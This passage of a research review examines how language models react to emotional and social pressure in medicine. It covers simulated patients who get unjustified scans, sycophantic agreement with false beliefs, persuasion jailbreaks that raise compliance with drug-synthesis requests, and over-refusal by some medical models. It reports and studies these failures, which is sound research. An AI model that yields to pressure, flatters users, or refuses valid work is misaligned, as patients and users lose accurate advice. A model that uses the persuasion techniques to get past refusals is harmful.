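| Slippery slope | 33.9% | +2.2 | 1.10 |
| Appeal to popularity | 11.9% | −19.8 | 0.29 |

None of the accounts cited here gives the acceptance rate for appeals to emotion, either overall or by type of text. Science-Based Medicine lists emotional appeals among the tactics that lowered acceptance, so their overall rate should be below the 31.7% baseline. It should also be above 11.9%, the rate for appeal to popularity, which produced the largest fall. The effect of emotional appeals could therefore be anywhere from trivial to very large.

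Some summaries report that eight of the ten fallacies lowered acceptance, but HCPLive reports that eight "significantly reduced or did not change" it, so some of the eight made no clear difference. The accounts do not specify whether the drop in acceptance for appeals to emotion was statistically significant, so even the direction of that effect is less certain than those summaries suggest.

The rises for authority and the slippery slope are small. Science-Based Medicine describes them as dramatic in one passage and very slight in another, and the second description is accurate. With a sample of 158,000, a gap of 2 points would be far too large to be due to chance if every prompt were an independent test. But the same 20 models judged the same claims repeatedly, so the effective sample is much smaller.

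The form of the question could also explain some of the rise. In the two examples from Science-Based Medicine, the neutral prompt asks whether the recommendation contains anything incorrect, while the authority prompt asks whether the statement is correct. A model with a slight tendency to answer "yes" would reject more claims under the first question and accept more under the second, even if the prompt didn't mention a senior clinician. If all ten fallacy prompts used the second form, this tendency would make the small rises less convincing and the large fall for popularity more convincing.

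Extra length is a less likely explanation for the drops in acceptance, because every fallacy prompt lengthened the claim, yet two raised acceptance while the others lowered it.

### Why discharge notes did worse than social media posts

The type of text had a larger effect than most of the fallacies. The table, based on *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, gives each source's neutral acceptance rate and the fallacies that raised it.

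| Source of the claim | Neutral acceptance rate | Fallacies that raised acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge notes | 46.1% | Authority, slippery slope |
| Social media posts | 8.9% | None |
| Vignettes | Low (no figure given) | Authority, and circular reasoning to a smaller extent |

Eyal Klang, another senior author, says in Mount Sinai's press release that for these models correctness matters less than how a claim "is written". The comparison between notes and posts does not establish this, because the two sources contained different claims. Physicians invented the errors in the notes, while the posts contained myths already circulating, although Science-Based Medicine describes them as the same claims in different styles.

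The myths may have been easier to recognize than the errors in the notes. One myth involved putting garlic in the rectum, and others equated certain foods with prescription blood thinners. The errors in the notes included advice to avoid citrus before laboratory tests and to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate it. People publish corrections of popular myths, which then become part of the models' training text, but probably nobody has published a correction about the laxative. To isolate the effect of clinical style, researchers would have to put the same false claim into both a note and a post.

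The mixture of sources also affects the overall rates. If the vignettes had the same neutral acceptance rate as the posts, about 61% of the neutral prompts must have come from discharge notes to produce an average of 31.7%. If the popularity prompts included the same share of notes, the acceptance rate in the notes would have been at most about 19%, even if every accepted claim was in a note, compared with 46.1% under neutral wording. Most of the fall must therefore have happened in the notes, since the neutral acceptance rate in the posts was already below 9%.

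The overall result for appeal to emotion probably also depends mostly on the notes. These are a slightly odd basis for conclusions about emotional misinformation, which people are more likely to see on social media than in a hospital record.

### Every claim was false

HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* notes that all the prompts contained misinformation. A model that rejected more claims, true or false, would therefore score better, even if it was no better at telling them apart.

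The appeal to popularity multiplied the odds of accepting a false claim by 0.29. If it had the same effect on the odds for true medical claims, a model that normally accepts 90% of them (an invented figure) would accept only 72%. Emotional appeals raise the same concern, because the benchmark cannot show whether emotional wording helps models detect errors or makes them more likely to reject whatever comes with it, including a frightened person's accurate account of medical advice.

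Results from the fallacy task suggest that general suspicion is at least part of the explanation. According to Science-Based Medicine, every model correctly identified more than 80% of the fallacy prompts, but the models also flagged up to 62% of the neutral ones as fallacious.

Refusals also make the score harder to interpret. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that MediPhi, a medical model, had an acceptance rate of 0% because it refused to answer almost every question. Science-Based Medicine notes that the researchers could not tell whether a model had actually checked a claim or had refused out of caution. The models also had to accept or reject each claim, with no option to express uncertainty.

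### Is the slippery slope a fear appeal?

A slippery slope argument is usually the claim that one step will lead through a chain of others to disaster. The benchmark's version, in the wording Dennstädt reports, was just a warning to the model that ignoring the statement could reportedly have serious medical consequences. Science-Based Medicine calls this approach "fear-based".

That is partly right. Like a fear appeal, the prompt emphasizes what will happen if people ignore some danger. But its tone is flat, it doesn't describe anybody's feelings, and it attributes the warning to unnamed others.

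The prompt also asserts that ignoring the advice is dangerous. This is a medical claim, so the wording goes beyond purely emotional framing, which would leave the facts unchanged. A model that accepts more claims after such a warning may be treating it as information about the patient's risk. It may also be erring on the side of caution, since wrongly dismissing good advice would do more harm if the warning were true. The benchmark does not separate these possibilities from an effect of fear.

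The result still qualifies the finding that emotion lowers acceptance. Open appeals to emotion seem to have made models more doubtful, but a calm warning of harm made them slightly less doubtful. Someone trying to get a model to accept a false claim might therefore do better with the warning, though it raised acceptance by only 2.2 points overall.

Slippery-slope arguments raised acceptance of false claims in discharge notes but made no material difference in social media posts. This may be because genuine discharge notes often warn patients about the consequences of ignoring instructions, so such a warning fits there. On forums, similar language is common in scare stories.

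The crisis narratives that did worst in the audit by Hussain and colleagues are a loose parallel, because they were much more dramatic than the benchmark's warning. But that audit tested whether models generate misinformation, not how they judge claims, so its results are not conclusive here. A better test would ask models to judge the same claims after two versions of the same warning, one in flat language and one in frightened language.

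### How politeness can raise compliance while emotion lowers acceptance

The benchmark results do not contradict those of the Zurich experiment, because the two studies tested different wording. Vinay and colleagues tested courtesy, which was not among the benchmark's ten fallacies, and their Zurich prompts did not include the emotional arguments that Omar and colleagues tested. The results would conflict only if the same wording had opposite effects on the same task.

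There may still be a deeper reason why one raised the rate of bad answers and the other lowered it. Three explanations are plausible, though some have better evidence than others.

Judging a claim is a different task from writing one. A model can write a post that it would classify as false, and the Zurich prompts in a sense required false content. In the benchmark, models only had to recognize false claims. Wording that makes a claim look dubious should therefore make models less likely to accept it, but not necessarily less likely to write it when asked.

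Chen and colleagues tested part of this explanation and found that models fulfilled requests for medical misinformation even when they had the knowledge to recognize the requests as factually flawed. This supports the idea that models will write claims they can recognize as false. The study did not vary emotion, so it does not show that emotional wording affects judging and writing in opposite directions. Neither Omar and colleagues nor Vinay and colleagues compared the two tasks.

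**In the benchmark, the emotion is part of the argument for a claim, not part of the user's request.** The user wants to know whether the claim is correct, so rejecting it disappoints nobody and is arguably the more helpful answer. A polite request, by contrast, comes from the person the model is trying to help.

Indirect evidence for this comes from *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, a preprint that also tested 20 models. The models played hospital staff who were asked, for example, to skip a patient's follow-up appointment. They chose from four responses, two of them harmful. Some prompts were neutral, while others applied one of six kinds of pressure: an order from a senior clinician, an offer to take responsibility, urgency, a threat, peer pressure, or language that reduced the patient to a step in a process. Of about 10.1 million responses, 11.7% were harmful. The rate was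 lowest for neutral prompts and highest for orders and offers to take responsibility.

Peer pressure is an especially useful comparison because, like the appeal to popularity, it suggests that other people have already agreed. In the benchmark, the appeal to popularity lowered acceptance by 19.8 points. The supplement to Omar's *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, which appears to be the same study as the preprint, gives figures for the invented cases. There, by contrast, peer pressure slightly raised the share of responses with the most harmful option, from 8.8% to 9.9%, when the prompt contained no safety reminder.

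The threat condition comes closer to an emotional appeal. A superior warned that refusing would lead to a poor evaluation or a report for unprofessional behavior. Omar describes the mechanism as fear of negative evaluation or formal sanction. When the prompt also contained a safety reminder, the most harmful option was slightly more common under threat (6.7% of responses) than under neutral wording (6.1%).

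These comparisons fit the explanation but do not isolate it, because the pressure was directed at the model and the task also changed from judging a claim to choosing an action. To separate the two, researchers could keep the judging task and change only who is distressed, either the claim's author or a user who hopes the claim is true. Until someone reports such a comparison, the explanation is a reasonable conjecture.

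**Models may treat obvious rhetoric as a sign that text is unreliable.** Emotional testimony and appeals to popularity are common in bad health advice, and models may have learned to associate them with it in training. The high detection rates in the fallacy task and the low acceptance of claims in social media posts are both consistent with this.

However, detecting a fallacy cannot be enough to make a model reject a claim. The models recognized fallacy prompts in general more than 80% of the time, yet one of the ten fallacies, the appeal to authority, made them more likely to accept a claim. More plausibly, models respond to whether the rhetoric resembles reliable medical writing. Good medical texts mention senior clinicians and warn of complications, but they rarely claim that everybody swears by a remedy.

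This version is also conjecture. If it is correct, emotional language should lower acceptance less in texts where emotion is normal, such as a patient's diary, than in a discharge note. A simpler check would be whether models rejected claims more often on the prompts where they also flagged a fallacy. The benchmark asked both questions about every claim, so Omar and colleagues should already have the data for this check.

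## Frightened and insistent patients in simulated consultations

A frightened patient who keeps asking can get many language models to grant a scan or prescription that guidelines advise against. In SycoEval-EM, the emergency care simulation by Peng and colleagues, simulated patients who expressed fear succeeded in 36.1% of consultations. Those who used other tactics did about as well, so the models may be responding to social pressure in general.

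Unlike the users in jailbreak experiments, these simulated patients represent people who sincerely believe they need the care they request.

### A consultation in which the model gives in

One simulated patient is 30 years old and has had a throbbing headache on one side for two days, with nausea and sensitivity to light. These symptoms suggest a migraine and include no warning signs, so guidelines advise against a CT scan. A failed consultation runs roughly like this:

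1. The patient describes the headache and asks for a scan.
2. The model, playing the doctor, explains that the symptoms fit a migraine and that a scan is unnecessary.
3. The patient expresses terror that it could be a brain tumour.
4. The model sympathizes and repeats its advice.
5. The patient briefly acknowledges the explanation, then insists that only a scan will bring peace of mind.
6. The model orders the scan.

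The patient's symptoms are the same at the end of the consultation as at the start. In one conversation that Peng and colleagues describe, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ordered the scan by the third exchange, although it had earlier cited the evidence against scanning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 faced the same kind of patient and refused to order the scan through all ten exchanges.

### How the simulation worked

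The researchers tested 19 models in October 2025. In the two scenarios besides the headache, a 40-year-old who hurt their back lifting something three days earlier wants opioids, and a 35-year-old with eight days of sinus symptoms wants antibiotics. Guidelines reserve antibiotics for bacterial sinusitis, one sign of which is symptoms lasting at least ten days.

Gemini 2.5 Flash played every patient, with instructions to pursue the request throughout, never accept a refusal and use one assigned tactic. Each tested model played the doctor five times for every combination of scenario and tactic, which gave 75 conversations per model and 1,425 in total.

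Besides the guideline, the doctor's instructions included a request for empathy. They described patient satisfaction and reduced anxiety as important, but required the model to balance these with sound medical advice. This fairly describes a doctor's job, but it also gives a model some reason to soothe a frightened patient by agreeing.

Two physicians independently rated 95 of the conversations to check the three models that served as judges. One physician found acquiescence in 45.3% of them and the other in 44.2%, and both agreed almost perfectly with the judges on which conversations showed it. Gemini 2.5 Flash both played the patient and served as a judge, which could have biased the results, but removing its vote changed no model's acquiescence rate by more than 2.7 percentage points.

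The simulation is a stress test and does not estimate how often real patients get unjustified care. Few people would repeat a request through ten exchanges without wavering. In an ordinary clinic, a human doctor would also have to approve the scan.

### Results by model and request

Acquiescence rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini to 100% for Mistral Medium 3.1. Seven models acquiesced less than 10% of the time, while six did so at least 52% of the time. After accounting for tactic and scenario, differences between models explained about 64% of the remaining variation. With only 75 conversations per model, an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%.

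The type of request also made a difference. The table's overall average and its figure for fear in the antibiotics scenario are calculated from the paper's other results.

| Request | Acquiescence, all tactics | Acquiescence, fear only |
|---|---|---|
| CT scan for headache | 44.0% | 50.5% |
| Antibiotics for sinusitis | 37.9% | 35.8% |
| Opioids for back pain | 27.2% | 22.1% |
| All three | 36.4% | 36.1% |

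An earlier version of Peng and colleagues' paper covered 20 models, and its abstract reported lower rates of 38.8% for scans and 25.0% for opioids.

GPT-5's overall rate of 17.3% is misleading because its results varied so much by request. It never granted opioids or antibiotics, but it ordered the scan in 52% of the headache consultations. Peng and colleagues suggest that models respond to how obvious the harm is. Opioids can cause addiction and overdose, which people write about a great deal, whereas an unnecessary scan causes less visible harm through radiation, cost and incidental findings that lead to more tests. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

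### Fear did about as well as the other tactics

The five tactics produced very similar acquiescence rates:

| Patient's tactic | Acquiescence rate |
|---|---|
| Citing supposed studies | 39.3% |
| Expressing fear | 36.1% |
| Describing what friends or earlier doctors did | 35.8% |
| Repeating the demand and challenging the doctor | 35.4% |
| Asserting that the matter is already settled | 35.1% |

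None of the ten comparisons between pairs of tactics was statistically significant. The odds ratio for fear compared with stories about friends and earlier doctors was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.37), so the data are compatible with fear lowering the odds by a quarter or raising them by more than a third. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more.

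The patient's instructions also make the tactics harder to compare. Under every tactic, they mentioned debilitating anxiety and told the model to be extremely persistent and act like a genuinely distressed person, so a patient assigned to cite studies may have sounded frightened too. The similar rates could reflect the five patients' shared insistence, their distress, or both.

The experiment also had no control in which a calm patient asked once and accepted the answer, so it cannot show how much a patient's fear added to the effect of a simple request.

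The simplest explanation is still that social pressure in general makes these models give in, and fear is one way to apply it. A model that tends to please its user would be prone to giving in whether the user cites a journal or worries about a tumour. This would also explain why results differed so much between models and so little between tactics.

Expressing fear may sway models more for some requests than others. The rate at which models gave in to frightened patients was 28 percentage points higher for scans than for opioids, the widest gap for any tactic. A possible reason is that a scan can address the fear directly by showing whether there is a tumour, while an opioid only treats pain. But each rate comes from only 95 conversations.

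### A patient who merely disagrees

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) included the kind of control that the emergency care simulation lacked. They gave nine models 1,391 cases from medical exams and case reports, rewritten as patients' own accounts. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses, and a simulated patient then replied three times without adding symptoms or test results.

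Four kinds of patient argued for a particular diagnosis. Two were frightened. One had spent hours reading about symptoms online, and the other could not face the model's diagnosis and hoped for something less serious. The third said that other AI systems disagreed, and the fourth claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed. Two other patients served as controls. One accepted the diagnosis and asked practical questions, and the other expressed vague doubt without proposing an alternative.

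The table shows how often the model's leading diagnosis had changed by the end of the consultation, and how often it had changed to the incorrect one the patient suggested. The 16% and 28% figures are calculated from the paper's averages.

| Simulated patient | Leading diagnosis changed | Patient's incorrect diagnosis adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the diagnosis | 16% | Not applicable |
| Expresses vague doubt | 65.0% | Not applicable |
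| Claims a rare disease | 85.7% | 43.0% |
| Other three, including both frightened patients | About 28% on average | 12.6% to 21.9% |

Vague doubt changed the leading diagnosis more than twice as often as did the group that included the frightened patients. This may be because the model can check a named disease against the symptoms, whereas vague doubt only suggests that the first answer was wrong, so the model may look for another.

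The rare-disease patient's success also shows that some forms of pressure can work better than others. This patient was frustrated and exhausted, but the story also included a long illness and many earlier consultations, which might lead a careful doctor to reconsider a diagnosis. Manoranjan and colleagues may therefore have changed the clinical picture, despite telling the patient not to add any medical history. The frightened patients also combined emotion with other arguments, as one cited websites and the other eventually mentioned a trusted person who agreed with them.

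Changing a diagnosis can be an improvement, because the models' first answers were often wrong. On the exam cases, their initial leading diagnosis was correct 19.9% to 60.3% of the time. But when the patient argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 32 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 60.3% to 48.9%, and GPT-5.6 Luna from 43.4% to 31.3%. The researchers chose these two models because they power the free versions of widely used chatbots, but tested them with reasoning turned off, so the results may differ from what users get.

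### Dramatic wording can also lead to less care

Emotional language does not always get a patient more treatment. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested how non-clinical changes to a patient's message affect models' treatment recommendations. They added typos and extra white space, removed gender markers, and used uncertain, dramatic or informal language. MIT News reports that changes in style or grammar made models more likely to recommend that patients manage their condition themselves.

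That is the opposite of what happened in the emergency care simulation, where pressure led to more care. The tasks were different, though. A patient who demands a scan tells the model exactly how to please them, while a dramatic message without such a demand does not. The model may also treat the dramatic style as a sign that the writer is exaggerating, but this is a guess, and it would not explain the effect of typos.

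An unnecessary scan has drawbacks, but wrongly advising a patient to stay at home can delay urgent treatment. Gourabathina makes this point in Learnopoly's *LLMS factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, a repost of the MIT article. The article also reports that the inconsistencies were greater in conversations and that, in follow-up work, the same changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians.

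The MIT result is only partly about emotion, because typos and white space have no emotional content. Even "dramatic" language covers more than fear. Researchers would need to compare frightened and calm versions of the same medical account to isolate the effect of distress.

*MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of medical consultations over several turns, includes both anxious and calm patients, but its example patients also differ in the medical details they give. Only the anxious patient mentions a father who had abdominal cancer, which could itself justify more tests.

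### An unjustified scan is different from a false statement

The judges in the emergency care simulation scored whether the model granted the patient's request, not whether its medical statements were true. A model that ordered a scan while accurately explaining that guidelines advise against it would therefore fail, while one that refused the scan but explained migraine incorrectly might pass.

The average acquiescence rate of about 36% therefore does not measure the share of conversations that contained misinformation. That share could be lower, because some models may have acquiesced without stating anything false, or higher, if models that refused made factual errors. Acquiescence does show that pressure can make a model abandon its guidance, which is a reason to suspect that pressure could also make it contradict facts.

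Manoranjan and colleagues tested something closer to misinformation by having some simulated patients claim to have diseases that do not exist. Gemma-3-27B gave the fictitious disease as its leading diagnosis in 50.0% of these conversations, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0% for Claude Sonnet 5. Such a diagnosis is a false medical statement, whatever treatment follows.

*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) also tested whether models would endorse false or unsafe beliefs. Joy and Farhan wrote 600 conversations, each with five patient messages, and ran them on 20 models under four sets of instructions. Topics included inappropriate medication, unsafe treatment at home and delaying urgent care. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, labelled an answer "unsafe agreement" if it validated the patient's belief or gave practical support for acting on it, even if the answer also contained warnings.

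| Patient's message | Unsafe agreement |
|---|---|
| 1. Asks about the belief, without pressure | 5.9% |
| 2. Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3. Cites friends or family | 39.0% |
| 4. Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5. Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The models usually gave safe advice at first, so a test with only one question would have missed most of the failures. Unsafe agreement dropped at the third message, but 46.3% of the answers at that point were ambiguous, neither clearly rejecting the belief nor supporting it. Averaged over all five messages, GPT-5.4-Mini had the lowest rate of unsafe agreement (21.9%), and the small open-weight model Gemma-3-4B had the highest (67.9%).

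These results measure misinformation more closely than an acquiescence rate does, but "unsafe agreement" still includes bad practical advice as well as false statements. None of the five messages was designed to express fear. In many conversations, the patient played down the danger and wanted permission to avoid a doctor, whereas the frightened headache patient wanted more medical attention. The messages also came in a fixed order, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of demanding agreement from the effect of the four messages before it.

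Longer conversations do not always make a model less reliable. According to *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), an earlier study by Fanous and colleagues found more sycophancy when a false medical claim appeared in the first message, before the model had given an answer, than when it came as a later challenge. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* distinguishes "shallow robustness", the ability to resist misleading initial context, from "deep robustness", the ability to maintain a correct answer when challenged.

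A single score for a whole conversation also cannot show when a model gave in. In the emergency care simulation, agreement at the first exchange counted the same as agreement at the tenth, so fear could have led models to agree sooner than the other tactics did without raising the final rate. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, by Kim, Luo and colleagues, measured resistance at every turn as users pushed back against ten models. Applying that measure to frightened and calm patients with the same symptoms would show whether models give in sooner to frightened ones.

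## Why models yield: human patterns, agreement and warmth

Models probably give in to emotional and social pressure because of how developers train them. Researchers have offered three explanations: models imitate how people respond to pressure, training on human ratings rewards agreement, and training models to be warm makes them less likely to contradict an upset user. All three have some experimental support, but they overlap, and the experiments do not fully separate them. Of the main experiments, only the one on warmth included users who express sadness.

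### Models may imitate people under pressure

A model's pretraining data contains many examples of people deferring to experts, returning favours and making exceptions for relatives. When a request contains the same cues, the model becomes more likely to continue with a helpful reply. This can happen without the model feeling flattered or obliged. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks, also attributes the success of persuasive prompts to the human dialogue in training text.

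If this explanation is right, a social cue should raise compliance even when it gives no good reason to answer. The effect should appear in models from different developers, since they all train on similar text. The models should also show some quirks of human behaviour, such as resistance to obvious manipulation.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, grouped them into 13 strategies and had a model rewrite harmful requests with each technique. Three techniques were emotional: positive appeals, negative appeals and storytelling. GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests but answered many of the rewritten ones. Logical argument and endorsement by an authority were among the most effective techniques, while threats were generally weaker.

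The study's best-known result is a success rate of at least 92% against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The attacker could run through all 40 techniques up to ten times for each request, for a maximum of 400 attempts, so the figure doesn't measure how likely a single emotional plea is to work.

### A persuasion study with 126,000 conversations

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2026) provides much better evidence that social cues matter. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, so the models worked through each request before answering. In every conversation, they asked for help making one of six regulated substances, including a steroid and an opioid, so the study is about drug production rather than medical misinformation.

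The team tested seven principles of persuasion. For each, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type.

Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, a rise of 16 percentage points, or 45% in relative terms, with an odds ratio of 1.93. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the odds more than doubled, which is slightly too high. According to Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, these rates include partial answers, so a model counted as compliant may have named some chemicals but left out the quantities.

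The table gives the results for each principle. The differences and odds ratios are calculated from the rounded rates.

| Principle | What the prompt added | Control | With persuasion | Difference (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request first | 47% | 83% | +36 | 5.5 |
| Unity | A relative asking, not a stranger | 23% | 45% | +22 | 2.7 |
| Social proof | Other people doing the same | 57% | 76% | +19 | 2.4 |
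| Authority | A famous scientist asking, not a stranger | 25% | 35% | +10 | 1.6 |
| Scarcity | A shortage of time | 54% | 63% | +9 | 1.5 |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% | +7 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | A favour to the model | 24% | 31% | +7 | 1.4 |

Only liking clearly counts as emotional framing, because praise changes only the social tone. Liking had one of the two smallest effects. Unity is borderline because a family tie usually involves feeling, but the published example expresses none and also changes the fact of who is asking. Scarcity could have been emotional if the user had panicked about a deadline, but the published example puts the time limit in a dry technical request to a piece of software.

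Nobody in the published examples begs, expresses fear or describes suffering. The study thus shows that models respond to social cues, but it provides little evidence about how they respond to distress.

Commitment produced the largest rise, possibly for reasons that have little to do with social pressure. In the published example, the control prompt contains only the question, while the persuasive version includes an earlier exchange in which the model answers a similar chemistry question. That exchange supplies relevant chemistry and an example of the model complying, and either could make another answer more likely. The average rise across the other six principles is about 12 points.

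Meincke and colleagues warn that the ranking in the table is also unreliable because the effects depended heavily on wording. Unity raised compliance by 22 points on average, but Knowledge at Wharton reports that it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% on requests involving one steroid.

The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This avoided the ceiling effect that made the gpt-4 results in the Zurich experiment hard to interpret. But it also means that the 16-point rise applies to requests that a model already answers some of the time. Persuasion could have much less effect on a request that a model refuses every time.

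### Newer models yielded less

The effect was much larger in *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), a preliminary study by most of the same researchers. Across 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. The odds ratio was 5.2, compared with 1.93 in the later study.

Newer models may be harder to persuade, but the comparison does not prove it. The earlier study used a small model without reasoning, and some of its requests were much milder, such as asking the model to insult the user. Nobody has reported running the old prompts on the new models in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the requests.

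Reasoning may have helped the models resist, because they sometimes identified praise as flattery before they answered. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance "plummets" when a model detects a tactic, so they had to make their prompts subtler, but they gave no figures. If the drop is real, a dramatic plea could be less effective than a mild one, which would fit the poor results for crisis narratives in the audit by Hussain and colleagues.

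### How well does imitation explain the results?

The results match the main predictions fairly well. Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, significantly for 19, even though the models came from three developers. Resistance to obvious persuasion is also a familiar human reaction.

Meincke and Shapiro described a more specific test to Dolan. Telling a model that a survey of people supported a request made it more likely to comply, but citing a survey of AI systems had no effect. This is what we would expect if models imitate human writing, which contains many examples of people following other people and hardly any of people following surveys of AI systems. Dolan does not give the sample size or the compliance rates, so the result is weak evidence without a fuller account.

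A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that some cues make a request look more legitimate. If a famous chemist asks about a synthesis, or if students commonly discuss it, the question is more likely to have an innocent purpose. A model could respond to that information without reproducing any human weakness. This explanation is less convincing for praise, which gives no information about the purpose of the request.

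The experiment also tested only finished products, which had already been trained on human feedback. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly why persuasion works, and their explanation includes feedback training as well as pretraining. A better test would compare the same model before and after feedback training. If imitation is enough to explain the effect, the model should already be sensitive to social cues before that training.

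### How human ratings come to reward agreement

Preference training can teach a model to agree with users even if no developer wants it to. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices.
3. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

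A common formula for the second step converts the scores of two answers, *r*(A) and *r*(B), into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Suppose that 60% of the time, raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user. The agreeing answer then needs a score about 0.41 higher, because the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4 is about 0.41.

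The third step can turn this slight preference into a strong one. In an idealised version of the training, the odds of the agreeing answer grow by a factor of e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model originally gave the two answers equally often. With β = 1, it ends up agreeing 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. With β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 58, and it agrees 98% of the time. The numbers are invented and real training is messier, but the example shows how raters with only a slight preference for flattery can produce a flattering model.

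The same process rewards accuracy when raters notice and penalise errors. Errors are harder to notice in medicine, because a rater without medical training may miss a false statement about a drug but can still tell whether the answer is pleasant.

People seem to prefer agreement in at least some settings. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* in which participants preferred sycophantic models to more candid ones, even when the sycophantic models gave bad advice. The advice was about personal relationships, and the participants were not rating answers to train a model. Still, if the people who provide training data share this preference, a reward model will learn it.

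This explanation predicts that a model will sometimes go along with a falsehood it has the knowledge to correct. It also predicts that the particular tactic will matter less than the user's evident wish for a certain answer, which fits the similar results for fear and other tactics in the emergency care simulation. If agreement is a trained tendency, a modest amount of different training should weaken it.

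Zeng and colleagues found a possibly relevant difference between developers: their persuasive prompts had no success against two early Claude models in three trials. They suggested that this might be because Anthropic, Claude's developer, used feedback from AI systems in training. But developers' methods differ in many ways, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from immune in the later persuasion study.

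### Drug requests that models had the knowledge to reject

Chen and colleagues tested whether models would write something that contradicted their own knowledge. They chose 50 drugs that each have one brand name and one generic name, ranging from very common to fairly rare in training text. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had shown that the models could match these names almost perfectly.

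The researchers then asked for a persuasive letter warning that a drug had new side effects and recommending the same drug under its other name. This is like warning people about Tylenol and telling them to take acetaminophen, its active ingredient, instead. A model that can match the names has enough information to see that the request makes no sense.

The three OpenAI models complied every time. Chen and colleagues then tried adding two hints to the prompt, one explicitly allowing the model to reject the request and the other telling it to recall how the brand and generic names were related. The table shows compliance rates, calculated from the rejections in the paper.

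| Model | Plain request | Permission to refuse | Both hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 36% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 38% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | Lower (no figure given) | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58% | Little change | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | Little change | At most 34% |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied with every request at first, but refused more than 60% of the time when the only change was permission to refuse. The permission gave them no new medical knowledge, so ignorance cannot explain why they originally complied. Their compliance can be explained by a strong default towards doing what the user asks.

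With both hints, Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, rejected 33 of 50 requests without explaining the flaw, up from one of 50 originally. This improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the model may have followed the suggestion that refusing was acceptable without using its information about the drugs. The hints could also make a model more likely to refuse any request, including valid ones, but Chen and colleagues report no test of this.

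### Training models to reject illogical requests

The researchers also fine-tuned two of the smaller models, training them further on 300 illogical drug requests paired with good refusals that OpenAI models had written after receiving both hints. For Llama 3 8B, the training took less than an hour and would cost under $10 on rented hardware.

They then tested the models on requests about 100 pairs of cancer drug names outside the training set. GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 30% to 99%. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct reason in 79% of cases and Llama 3 8B in 70%. The improvement also carried over to singers, writers and places with two names, so the models had learned something more general than a list of drugs.

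The training also made the models somewhat less likely to comply with reasonable requests. Of 20 valid requests, including some based on real drug recalls, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not lead to excessive refusal, since the models explained their refusals and performed about as well as before on general tests. That seems generous given that Llama 3 8B refused eight of the 20, though such a small sample gives only a rough estimate.

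These results show that compliance was a default that instructions and training could change, but not where that default came from. Human ratings may have caused it, but so could ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches models to do as they are told without relying on any human preference for flattery. Chen and colleagues call the behaviour sycophancy, but their user asked for a letter, not approval of an opinion, so obedience describes it at least as well.

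### Training for warmth lowered accuracy

Developers increasingly train chatbots to sound friendly and caring. People who want to be kind may soften an unwelcome truth or avoid contradicting a friend. A model that learns a warmer style from human language might also learn these habits. If so, its accuracy should fall most when the correct answer contradicts the user, especially if the user seems vulnerable.

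Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this in GPT-4o and four open-weight models of different sizes. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned all five models on the rewritten responses and compared each model with its original version.

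The warm models made more errors on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, which the researchers had reworded as questions about a relative, 8.4 points on a test of common falsehoods, 5.4 points on conspiracy theories and 4.9 points on general trivia. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task, and the average relative increase was 60.3%. The average increases for the plain questions are all below the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract, which presumably reflects particular models or harder conditions.

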